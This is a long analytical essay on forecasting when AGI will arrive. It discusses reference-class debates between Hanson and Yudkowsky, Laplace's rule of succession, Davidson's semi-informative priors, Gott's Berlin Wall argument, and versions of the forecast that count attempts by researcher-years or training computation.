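Discounting a claim because it sounds strange is the practice that most needs its own name. Many people's first reaction to forecasts of AGI is that they resemble science fiction or the teachings of a doomsday cult. A forecaster could turn this reaction into a proper base rate by collecting claims that sounded equally strange to informed people at some past date and counting how many came true. People who discount strange claims rarely do this, so they don't know how large the discount should be.

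By Bayes' rule, strangeness counts against a claim only if false claims sound strange more often than true ones. This is surely so for claims in general, but it is less clear for claims about very large changes, because a correct forecast of such a change, such as a physicist's description of the atom bomb in 1930, would also have sounded strange. Counting strangeness as evidence also risks counting the same consideration twice. Davidson's person in isolation has already lowered the probability of AGI because enormous changes are rare, and should not lower it again because an enormous change is hard to take seriously.

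### Yudkowsky, Hanson and the rival classes

The best-known argument about whether reference classes can help forecast AI began in June 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Outside View of Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson looked at perhaps four past jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concluded that another was "perhaps overdue", and that it would probably not let a single AI in a basement take over the world. He predicted that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, partly because inside views let them show off what they know.

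Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and our souls must exist in the house of Hades. Yudkowsky imagines a Plato who has read Kahneman. Whenever his opponent, Phaecrinon, mentions a difference between death and sleep, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. Phaecrinon asks why life should not be compared to a candle instead, which burns out and does not relight itself. Plato's only defence is that the likeness to sleep is self-evident.

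Plato has one good reply, which is that if people may argue about reference classes, every manager of a late software project will say that his belongs with the projects that finished on time. Phaecrinon answers that such managers are fools, but a rule for restraining them should not bind everyone else. He says that the outside view works best when many people have attempted the same kind of task, faced the same kind of difficulties and usually been too optimistic. Engineers can do better than the outside view when they understand every part of a machine, which is how they landed people on the moon at the first attempt. For things that are both new and poorly understood, neither method may work well. People who disagree about how such a thing works at least make claims that evidence could test, which gives them a way to resolve the dispute that people with different "self-evident" classes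 lack.

In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), Hanson replied that he had never claimed his outside view was the only one or the best, or that it trumped every inside view. He thought the two approaches were usually about equally valuable. He granted that people disagree more about which cases to include when they know less. But ignorance also makes it harder for someone modeling the workings of a future AI to choose a few factors to concentrate on and guess their values. He saw no general rule that uncertainty favors inside views.

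Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2010, after a LessWrong contributor called taw dismissed the idea of an AI-driven upheaval. Taw's reason was that it belonged to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a supposed success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky called the exchange of such classes "reference class tennis". Hanson's class implied a jump in growth across the whole economy, and taw's implied that nothing would happen. Yudkowsky could add a third class, made up of the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which implied that anyone expecting things to go on much as before would be badly wrong. Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that it resembled their examples. Yudkowsky suspected that people in such disputes look for a class that supports what they already believe, then use the phrase "outside view" to hide how they chose it.

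Yudkowsky also objected that people were using the phrase to end arguments. Experiments have shown that students' forecasts get worse when they think further about their plans, so students can reasonably stop at "When did I finish last time?" No experiment has shown this for forecasts about self-improving AI. In the comments, Hanson called the charge unfair because he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson did not usually try to halt the conversation, but maintained that he had done so in the 2008 post. Another commenter thought Hanson had only predicted that one type of evidence would be weak, which people are entitled to do.

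Hanson's post ended by asking for a "wary open mind", so he was not forbidding replies. But calling objections excuses before hearing them does not show that they are wrong, and anyone who uses a class of four ancient transitions has to answer the objection that "this case is too different". The original method allows for that objection, because the definition Hanson quoted from Kahneman and Lovallo includes comparing the case at hand with the other members of the class to judge where it falls among them.

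Hanson has the stronger argument about alternatives, because a poor reference class may still be the best way to estimate a date. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes, but said that this would give only "weak, vague predictions". Someone might be right that self-improving AI will eventually speed up progress and still have no idea whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2080. Yudkowsky has Plato say that an outside view can be a bad estimate and still be the best one available.

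### A technology, a species or an overpromised program

Kokotajlo illustrates analogy with the choice between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. He imagines a speaker who is torn but leans towards the species. Skeptics often prefer to think of AI as one more research program whose researchers have promised too much. The three comparisons seem to lead to very different estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

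General-purpose technologies are those that many industries adopt and build on, such as steam power, electricity and computing. Even generous lists contain only a couple of dozen. They took a long time to change the economy because firms had to redesign factories, train workers and wait for equipment to get cheaper. In Davidson's histories, steam power took 148 years to spread, electrification 80 and computing 70. If AI began to spread in 1956, these durations imply that it would have its full effect between 2026 and 2104. If it began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the range is 2092 to 2170. AGI would still face some of the same delays, since people would have to build machines and change laws, but it might avoid others because it could do much of the planning and retraining itself.

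The class of species with human-like intelligence has one member. Neanderthals and other extinct relatives belonged to the same lineage, so they are hardly independent cases. By the dates in Hanson's post, almost 600 million years passed between the first animal brains and the first humans. Using that interval to set the chance of AGI at one in 600 million per year would be a mistake, because AI researchers are deliberately trying to produce intelligence, unlike natural selection. AGI would share with humans a general ability to solve new problems, which let humans spread without waiting for other species to adapt to them. The comparison therefore suggests that change could be fast once AGI exists, but it can't be used to estimate when AGI will arrive.

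The class of overpromised programs is larger. There is no agreed list, but it might include fusion power, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, and dozens of others. A program only qualifies by failing to deliver what was promised, so the success rate is 0% by definition. A fair version would include every program whose leaders promised a breakthrough within, say, fifteen years. That would add the moon landing, which Kennedy promised in 1961 and NASA achieved in 1969, and the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a fifteen-year plan and finished in 2003. Nobody seems to have counted how many programs in this wider class succeeded. The causes of overpromising still apply to AI, because researchers and companies need money and overlook obstacles they have not yet met. This is a good reason to expect AGI later than its builders announce, but it doesn't show how much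 later.

These comparisons mostly bear on different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Overpromised programs help in judging how far to trust the builders' dates. Past technologies are relevant to how long adoption takes, and the human species to what happens once an intelligence can act for itself. None of them gives a good estimate of when AGI will first exist. They do conflict over how long after AGI transformative AI would arrive. That depends on whether people would need to reorganize around AGI, a causal question that adding more cases would not settle.

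### Four tests of a class

A forecaster can begin by counting the independent cases in the class. Steam engines, railways and factories count as one precedent for transformative AI if all of them belong to the industrial revolution. One or two cases can show that something is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it happens.

The next test is whether the forecaster chose the class before knowing what answer it would give. Kahneman's textbook team passes, since he asked the curriculum expert how similar teams had fared before anyone had worked out the answer. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), taw suggested that disputes over classes go away only when people agree on the class in advance, as they can when forecasting the costs of public projects. He thought agreement would be harder for climate science, because anyone who files climate scientists under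 "mainstream science" has already given their findings great credence. Most AGI forecasters already know roughly what answers the popular classes give, so they cannot fully pass, but they can still report the results of every class they considered, including those they rejected.

The forecaster should also list what caused the outcome in the past cases and ask whether each cause is present for AI. Yudkowsky recommends stating the past events as bare facts, without a shared label such as "singularity", and seeing how much they still imply. According to MinibearRex's 2012 summary, Hanson's post *Test Near, Apply Far* advises against inventing concepts that apply only to remote things and favors those that have proved useful nearby. For example, someone who wants to treat AI as a general-purpose technology could first check whether that concept would have predicted how quickly firms adopted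 the internet.

Doubt about whether a class fits can matter more than its base rate. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that taw's class, with its success rate of 0%, is the right one for AGI, and would put the probability of AGI by some date at 20% if it is the wrong one. The combined probability is 2%, all of it from the 10% chance that the class is wrong.

The last test is to move the boundary of the class a little and see whether the answer changes. Kahneman's team could have compared itself with software projects or building projects instead of other curriculum teams, and would still have expected to finish late. Davidson's results for ambitious technologies and for economic revolutions differ, but both leave AGI a real possibility. The answer from taw's class depends much more on the boundary. If "beliefs in the coming of a new world" becomes "predictions of a major new technology", the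 success rate is no longer 0%, because the class now includes correct predictions of nuclear weapons and space travel. A forecaster who finds such a reversal should work out which side of the boundary AI belongs on, or give a range wide enough to include both answers.

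## Turning years without success into a probability

Davidson's estimate of 1/300, which he drew from his reference classes, reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. By the start of 2021, forecasters also knew that 64 years of attempts had failed, so they needed a rule for how much each year of failure should lower the estimate. Davidson starts with the oldest such rule, shows why it doesn't suit AGI, and then modifies it.

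### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest estimate of a probability is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. For AGI this is 0 out of 64, so a forecaster using it would conclude that AGI will never arrive, and would have concluded the same after one year without success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a more cautious estimate when he asked how sure people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

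Suppose that every year of research has the same chance p of producing AGI, and that nobody knows what p is. Laplace's starting assumption is a uniform prior, which makes p as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. If the true chance is p, then n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule each value of p keeps weight in proportion to that number. After 64 failures, a chance of 1/10 keeps about 0.1% of its original weight, while a chance of 1/1000 keeps 94%. The probability that the next year succeeds is the average of p under the new weights:

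∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* uses billiard balls to derive the rule without calculus. A first ball rolls across a table and stops at a random point. Its distance from the left edge, as a share of the table's width, is p, the chance of success in each later trial. Each trial is another ball, which succeeds if it stops to the left of the first. After n failures, the first ball is further left than all the others, so the next ball succeeds only if it is the leftmost of all n + 2 balls. Each ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the chance of success is 1/(n + 2).

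Davidson uses the rule to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He chose that date because Holden Karnofsky had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. After 64 years without success, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. If it doesn't arrive that year, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that it doesn't arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

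### What the rule implies about 1957

At the Dartmouth meeting in 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years. Anyone who knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have started much lower. Their estimate for 2021 should also be lower than the rule's, because they had that reason for doubt in addition to the years of failure.

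Other supposedly neutral priors have the same problem. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, also gives 50% for the first year, and 82% for the first ten. A LessWrong post, *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession*, objects that a uniform prior gives a chance below 0.0001 the same probability as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. For AGI, the uniform prior gives a 1% probability that the yearly chance is below 1/100. Before any research has happened, someone who starts from this prior is therefore 99% sure that AGI will have at least an even chance of arriving within 69 years.

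The rule's answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. The 91% for the first ten years becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month, though nothing about AI research has changed. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. The first treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The second treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started from different priors. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11.

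Davidson's figure for 2036 hardly depends on the length of a trial. Two-year trials give 19.5%, and monthly trials give 20.0%. By 2021 there had been so many failures that, if a forecaster had started out very optimistic, exactly how optimistic no longer mattered. Starting out fairly doubtful instead would still change the figure a great deal.

### The general rule

Davidson replaces the uniform prior with a wider family, the beta distributions. A forecaster who uses a beta prior behaves as if they had already watched some trials, which Davidson calls virtual observations. Laplace's rule corresponds to one virtual success and one virtual failure. The probability of success on the first trial is the share of virtual observations that are successes.

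Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. There are then vN virtual observations in all. After n real failures, the forecaster has v successes out of vN + n observations, so

chance that the next trial succeeds = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule again. When v = 1, the chances of failure in successive years cancel as they did before, and the result is simple enough to work out by hand:

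chance of success within m further trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

N represents how hard AGI looked in advance. With one virtual success, N − 1 is the number of trials the forecaster originally thought would give an even chance of success. The start date and the definition of a trial determine how many failures have happened (n) and how many chances remain before the deadline (m). Here a trial is a calendar year and the count starts in 1956, though other choices are possible. The number of virtual successes determines how much each failure lowers the estimated probability of success.

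A lower first-trial probability avoids giving AGI an absurdly high chance of arriving in the 1950s. At 1/300, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is about 3%. The length of a trial also doesn't matter if the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability to match a belief about a fixed period. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance in its first 20 years needs a first-trial probability of 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2161 for monthly ones. Both give the same forecast for every later date, because switching to months multiplies N − 1, n and m by twelve.

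### Choosing the number of virtual successes

Two people can give the same probability and hold it with different firmness. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, even after ten tails in a row. Someone who starts with a uniform prior about the coin's bias also says 1/2 at first, but only 1/12 after ten tails. Virtual successes express this difference. Davidson shows their effect on a forecaster who begins with a yearly chance of 1/100:

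| Virtual successes | After 50 failed years | After 100 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, mainly because he finds the resulting updates reasonable. If the yearly chance of AGI were 1/100, 50 years of failure would happen about 60% of the time, so it should not cut the estimate to a sixth of its starting value, as it does with 0.1 virtual successes. A cut that large would make sense only for someone who had thought AGI must be either very easy or very hard. A hundred years of failure would happen only 37% of the time, so it should lower the estimate by more than it does with 10 virtual successes. Such a small update would suit someone who had many closely similar projects to learn from, which nobody has for AGI.

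There are two lesser reasons to set v at 1 or below. Davidson thinks a yearly chance between 0 and 1/10,000 is more likely than one between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires v to be at most 1. Setting v to 1 also makes the numbers easier to think about, because N − 1 is then the median wait.

Sevilla and Erdil think Davidson justifies his choice of v less well than his choice of first-trial probability, and they would like a more rigorous treatment. The criticism is fair, since his main argument is that some updates look right to him. But the choice has a limited effect within his range. Setting v to 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036, seen from 2021, from 8.9% to 6.4% at a first-trial probability of 1/100, from 4.2% to 3.6% at 1/300, and from 1.5% to 1.4% at 1/1000.

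Even these differences overstate the effect for someone who reasons from reference classes. If the reference classes suggest a 50% chance of success within a century, a forecaster who uses 0.5 virtual successes needs a first-trial probability closer to 1/50 than to 1/100 to match that chance. The estimate for 2036 is then about 8.0%, less than a percentage point below the original.

The number of virtual successes matters more for the distant future. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one.

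### The forecast from 2021 and from the end of 2026

The table's third column gives Davidson's results for AGI by the end of 2036, with one virtual success. The last column repeats the calculation from the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, assuming no system qualifies as AGI before then. The second column gives the chance of success in the first 16 years of research, as a forecaster would have seen it in 1956, to show how much the failures changed the estimate.

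| First-trial probability | First 16 years, seen from 1956 | By 2036, seen from the start of 2021 | By 2036, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/200 | 7.4% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/500 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/2000 | 0.79% | 0.77% | 0.48% |
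| 1/3000 | 0.53% | 0.52% | 0.32% |

Between 2021 and the end of 2026, the central figure falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain before the end of 2036. The six more years of failure count for very little as evidence against AGI. In the formula, m/(N − 1 + n + m), moving forward six years adds six to n and subtracts six from m, so the denominator stays the same while the numerator falls from 16 to 10. Every probability therefore shrinks to 10/16 of its old value, and would keep falling in a straight line to zero at the end of 2036.

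To isolate the effect of the failures, the forecaster can keep the length of the period fixed. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 4.22%. After six more years without AGI, the chance for the 16 years from 2027 to 2042 is 4.16%. If the end date were fixed instead, the chance would also fall because fewer years would remain.

The same arithmetic also changes the median date. With one virtual success, each year of failure adds a year to the median wait, so the median date moves two years later. At 1/300, the median was 2255 when calculated from 1956, and is 2395 when calculated from the end of 2026. These dates look strange next to most AI forecasts because the isolated person has heard nothing about what AI systems can do.

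People often argue that AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have been failing to build it for so long. The table shows why this argument can't justify a very low probability. With one virtual success, 64 years of failure lower even the most hopeful 1956 forecaster's probability for the following 16 years only to about 20%. Someone who began with Laplace's rule would need almost 1,600 years of failure before their probability for the next 16 years fell below 1%.

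A skeptical forecaster's low estimate comes almost entirely from their starting assumption, because the years of failure barely change it. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is about 1.6% before research begins and 1.5% after 64 years without success. Using one virtual success and calendar years since 1956, a forecaster in 2021 needs a first-trial probability below about 1/1,520 to put AGI by 2036 below 1%. Before seeing any failures, that forecaster would have expected AI research to need some 1,500 years to reach an even chance of success.

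Davidson concludes that an estimate much below 5% must come mainly from such an expectation. A forecaster could instead use very few virtual successes. With 0.1, even a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives only 2.0% in 2021, but this again implies the odd belief that AGI was bound to be either very easy or very hard. The forecaster could also count failures from long before 1956, which needs a separate defense. Otherwise, a very low figure must be justified with evidence about AI itself, such as how far present systems fall short, and the argument no longer rests on the years of failure.

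### Ever-shorter trials and Gott's argument

The seismologists' disagreement suggests asking what happens to Laplace's rule as trials get shorter and shorter. Suppose that T years have passed without success, that the deadline is t years away, and that each year contains k trials. The rule then gives kt/(1 + kT + kt). As k grows, the 1 on the bottom stops mattering, and the probability of success approaches

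t/(T + t)

With T = 64 and t = 16 this is 20%, and with T = 70 and t = 10 it is 12.5%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the formula for events that have never happened, and credit Eric Neyman with the idea of taking this limit. They write it as the equivalent probability of no success, (1 + t/T)⁻¹.

They also approach it by assuming that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate. A forecaster who knows nothing about the rate should give the same answers whether they measure it per day or per century, and the only prior that meets this condition weights each rate in proportion to one divided by the rate. The total weight is infinite, so this is not a proper probability distribution, but updating on a single observed event makes it one. After S events in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

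If nothing has happened yet, S is 0 and the formula gives a 100% chance that nothing ever will, which is the same hasty conclusion as 0 out of 64. Sevilla and Erdil avoid this by adding one virtual success. They acknowledge that this artificially makes low rates unlikely, so the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. There is such a reason for AGI, and because there are no real successes to learn from, the virtual one has a large effect on the result.

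The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 without mentioning trials or rates. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and had no reason to think he was there at a special point in its history. The share of the Wall's life that had passed was therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Something that has lasted T years will end within the next t years only if more than T/(T + t) of its life is over, and the chance of that is t/(T + t). Gott calculated that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

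For AGI, Gott's argument applies to the period of AI research without AGI. That period will be 70 years long at the end of 2026, so the argument gives it an even chance of ending by 2096. Sevilla and Erdil point out that adding a virtual success has the same effect as assuming that the observer is equally likely to look at any moment, so Gott's argument is not independent support for Laplace's rule. The assumption is doubtful for AGI, because people ask when AGI will arrive much more often when AI is advancing quickly than when it is stagnant.

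The argument also leaves out what people know about how long such things last. Davidson imagines somebody who sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month. Most buildings last far longer, so the guess would be sensible only if this one had already lasted much longer than expected. Likewise, after one year of AI research Gott's formula gives an even chance of AGI in the second year, and after 30 years it gives an even chance in the next 30. The estimate after 30 years might be reasonable, but the one after a single year would have been silly, because everyone already had grounds to think that AGI would take more than a year or two.

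As the trials get shorter, Davidson's rule with one virtual success becomes t/(M + T + t), where M is the median wait the forecaster expected at the start. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore gives the same result as Gott's formula would if AI researchers had already failed for 299 years before 1956. After thousands more years of failure, those extra 299 years would matter little and the two formulas would nearly agree. After 70 years they still differ widely, with Davidson's rule giving a 2.6% probability of AGI by 2036 and Gott's formula giving 12.5%.

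### Whether AI research is a series of draws

In *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor objects that the rule treats events as independent, whereas improving technology presumably makes AGI more and more likely. The rule does connect the trials, since each failure lowers the forecaster's estimate for the next one. But it unrealistically assumes that the same unknown chance applies every year. Because the estimate also falls with each failure, this assumption makes 1957 the most likely single year for AGI. Yet researchers in 1957 had weak computers and few of the ideas they would need, so they could not have built AGI however lucky they were.

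The rule can be defended without assuming that a fixed chance exists, but that defence doesn't work here. Zabell (1989), a history of the rule and its critics, credits the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti with perfecting the rule. De Finetti showed that people may reason as if there were a fixed but unknown chance whenever they consider every ordering of the same successes and failures equally likely. Anyone who thinks a breakthrough was more plausible in the sixtieth year of AI research than in the first does not consider every ordering equally likely.

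The LessWrong commenter who called a "first trial" meaningless, in response to Epoch AI's summary, also denied that its probability could be related to the success of all later trials. This objection is stronger than saying that nobody can measure that probability. If the 1957 trial was hopeless for reasons that no longer apply, we can learn nothing about 2027 from its chance of success.

Davidson replies in his Appendix 12 that the method doesn't need trials. A forecaster could instead draw a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive after each possible amount of total effort. For one virtual success, the height of Davidson's curve at year n is approximately (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)². The curve starts at about 1/N and declines slowly, reaching a quarter of its starting height by the time the chance that AGI has arrived is 50%. The first-trial probability is then only the curve's starting height,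 and nobody has to believe that a real random trial took place in 1957. The remaining question is whether a more realistic curve would give a very different probability for 2036.

He thinks it would differ by less than a factor of two if the forecaster keeps the same views on how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast research will grow. One check is to make the curve decline more slowly by holding the yearly chance constant at 1/300. This raises the probability of AGI by 2036, seen from 2021, from 4.2% to 5.2%. A completely flat curve gives 5.3%. At 1/100, the same changes raise the probability from 8.9% to 15% and 16%, both just within the factor of two.

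As another check, Davidson accounts for the hopeless early years by supposing that AGI requires several independent tasks, such as human-level vision and human-level planning, and applying the rule to each task separately. AGI arrives when the last task is finished, so success is very unlikely at first, and the yearly chance rises for some decades before it declines. He adjusts the first-trial probabilities so that AGI still has about a 25% chance in its first century, as it does under the original rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of AGI by 2036 then rises to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with 100. Calculated from the end of 2026, the corresponding figures are about 3.4% and 4.5%, compared with 2.6% for the original rule.

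Making AGI depend on more tasks makes AGI by 2036 more likely because the probability for the whole century is fixed. Probability that the original rule assigned to the 1950s and 1960s moves to later years, much of it to years that are still ahead. Davidson got similar results from a model in which researchers must finish the tasks one after another.

These checks answer most of the objection about independence. A forecaster who believes that AGI had roughly a 25% chance in its first century gets a similar probability of AGI by 2036 from several quite different models of how research works. But this depends on fixing the chance for the first century. If the forecaster instead fixes the chance for the first 500 years and assumes 100 tasks, a starting value of 1/300 gives a probability of about 2.9% by 2036, seen from 2021, which is still within a factor of two of the original rule's 4.2%.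 A starting value of 1/1000 gives about 0.1%, compared with 1.5% under the original rule. Davidson mentions this as a way to reach a very low estimate. He thinks it deserves some weight, but that nobody should be confident in it given what other fields have achieved in a century.

His reply therefore moves the dispute from the first year of AI research to the first century. This is an improvement because people can use the histories of other technologies to guide them about centuries, but have nothing to guide them about that first year. It doesn't help someone who thinks those histories have no bearing on AGI, since they could object to any curve, even their own. Davidson also allows an exception for a model that singles out 2021 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely, but he thinks someone isolated since 1956 would have no grounds for one.

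The models with several tasks also assume that the forecaster doesn't know how many remain. In 2020 there might have been 50 left or only one. Suppose the forecaster knew that researchers had been working on three independent tasks since 1956 and had finished none of them. Even using Laplace's rule for each task, which starts with a very optimistic probability, the chance of finishing all three would be 0.8% by 2036, compared with 20% for a single task, and only 22% by 2120. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, under which having already solved 997 other tasks would not raise the probability of solving the last three. A forecaster can find out which tasks remain only by looking at what AI systems can do.

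## Choosing what counts as an attempt and when to start counting

So far, each calendar year since 1956 has counted as one attempt at AGI. This gives a year in the 1950s, when perhaps ten people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when about 22,400 people published research on it. If AGI depends on how much work people do, and that amount is growing quickly, the years up to 2036 contain far more attempts than an equal number of earlier years. Davidson therefore repeats his calculation, first counting each 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as an attempt, then counting each 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with training computation.

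### Why a percentage

A simpler unit would be one researcher-year, but it gives strange forecasts. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, most researcher-years are recent, so nearly all the probability of AGI falls within a period of about 20 years. And even after a thousand years of failure by an ever-growing field, the forecaster would be as confident about the following year as they had ever been. Davidson thinks neither result suits someone who can't estimate the difficulty of AGI to within a few orders of magnitude.

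With a percentage, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 is as likely to produce AGI as going from one million to two million. Davidson derives this from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if ideas get harder to find. As long as φ is below 1, A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), where R is all the research done so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R squared, and a 1% rise in R always raises A by 2.01%.

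There is good evidence that φ is below 1. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a fairly steady rate. If φ were 1 or more, technological growth should have sped up. But the derivation also assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson supports this only with his impression that each such rise brings a similar amount of noticeable progress. The computation-based version makes both assumptions too, with the largest training run in place of R.

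### Researcher-years

Changing the unit should make no difference for a field that grows at the usual rate, because the histories behind the 1/300 estimate already include ordinary growth. Davidson takes the usual rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. He estimates that AI research grows by about 11% a year.

At 4.3% growth, a field gets through about 4.2 rises of 1% each year, and at 11% it gets through about 10.5. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 become 159, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 become 40. A first-trial probability of 1/300 per ordinary year still means a median wait of 299 ordinary years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

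40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

The extra failures lower the estimate, which would be almost 10% if the faster pace applied only to the future. If AI research has kept growing at 11%, calculating from the end of 2026 reduces the 8% to 5%.

Both growth rates are debatable. The 11% rate comes from a count of peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years. Other measures Davidson found range from 3% to 21%, which would give estimates for 2036 of 3.2% to 11%. The 4.3% rate may be too low, since small fields plausibly grow faster than research as a whole. Doubling it to 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, lowers the estimate for 2036 to 5.1% and removes most of the increase over the estimate based on calendar years.

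A hiring boom also raises the growth rate of total researcher-years only gradually. If the number of AI researchers starts growing at 16% a year instead of 11%, the total will grow at less than 16% for some time, because it includes all the work from before the boom.

With this unit and a 1956 start, the probability can never exceed 20% (16/80) seen from 2021, or 12.5% seen from the end of 2026, because faster steady growth multiplies the numbers of past failures and future attempts by the same factor. Gott's formula gives the same figures.

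### Training computation

Davidson has no list of how much computation ambitious technologies required, so he converts his estimate for researcher-years using an exchange rate, which is the number of doublings of the largest training run that count as much as one doubling of all AI research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about 5.5 halvings while total AI research roughly doubled. Davidson uses an exchange rate of 5.

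This makes a doubling of computation look rather unimportant. Davidson explains that computation could still drive much of the progress in AI, even if each doubling adds little, because it has grown so fast.

Over 299 ordinary years, total research would grow by about 5.5 factors of ten. If each of these corresponds to five factors of ten in computation, that is equivalent to about 27.3 factors of ten in computation. Davidson starts counting from what one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 factors of ten, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on a single run for its language model GPT-3, which is about 6.7 factors of ten more than one dollar. Computation had therefore grown by 17.7 factors of ten without AGI being developed.

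For the years to 2036, he expected the price to fall by another two factors of ten and considered two spending paths. On the cautious path, the most expensive run by 2036 costs $100 million, and on the aggressive path it costs $100 billion. Including the fall in price, the largest run grows by 3.3 factors of ten on the cautious path and 6.3 on the aggressive one:

- cautious: 3.3 ÷ (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) ≈ 7%
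- aggressive: 6.3 ÷ (27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3) ≈ 12%

The average is about 10%. The results depend heavily on the exchange rate between research and computation. If one doubling of research is worth only one doubling of computation, the two results are 13% and 22%. If it is worth ten, they are 4.4% and 8.1%. Starting from $100 instead of one dollar matters less, adding about two percentage points.

Davidson also tries three methods that use biology to guess how much computation AGI needs. They rely on an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second:

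- **Lifetime.** A brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run is that large, with 1956 as the start. This gives 12% by 2036, averaged over the two spending paths.
- **Evolution.** The nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history did perhaps 10⁴¹ operations. AGI has an even chance by that point, but the count starts only at 10²¹, roughly what a brain does in two weeks, because developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to fix its faults. This gives 18%.
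- **Even spread.** This method gives AGI an 80% chance of needing between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, spread evenly over the 20 factors of ten. It gives 22%.

His central estimate of 15% is roughly the average of these three and the exchange-rate method. He says he doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. Most of the rise from 10% to 15% comes from the last two, which start counting so late that GPT-3 was only about 300 times larger than their starting point.

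### The spending paths against what happened

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so on Davidson's cautious path the largest run would reach about 6.5 × 10²⁶ by the end of 2036. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cost $490 million to train. Its training compute was 3.2 factors of ten above GPT-3's, so in about five years developers achieved almost all of the increase on the cautious path, which was 3.3 factors of ten by the end of 2036. The cost was nearly five times what that path allowed for 2036.

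The price of computation also seems to have fallen faster than Davidson expected. The cost of the largest run rose about a hundredfold between the two models while the computation rose about 1,700-fold. This implies that the price per unit of computation fell by a factor of about 16, whereas his assumption implies a factor of about 4 over five years. The cost estimates may not be strictly comparable, so the factor of 16 is rough.

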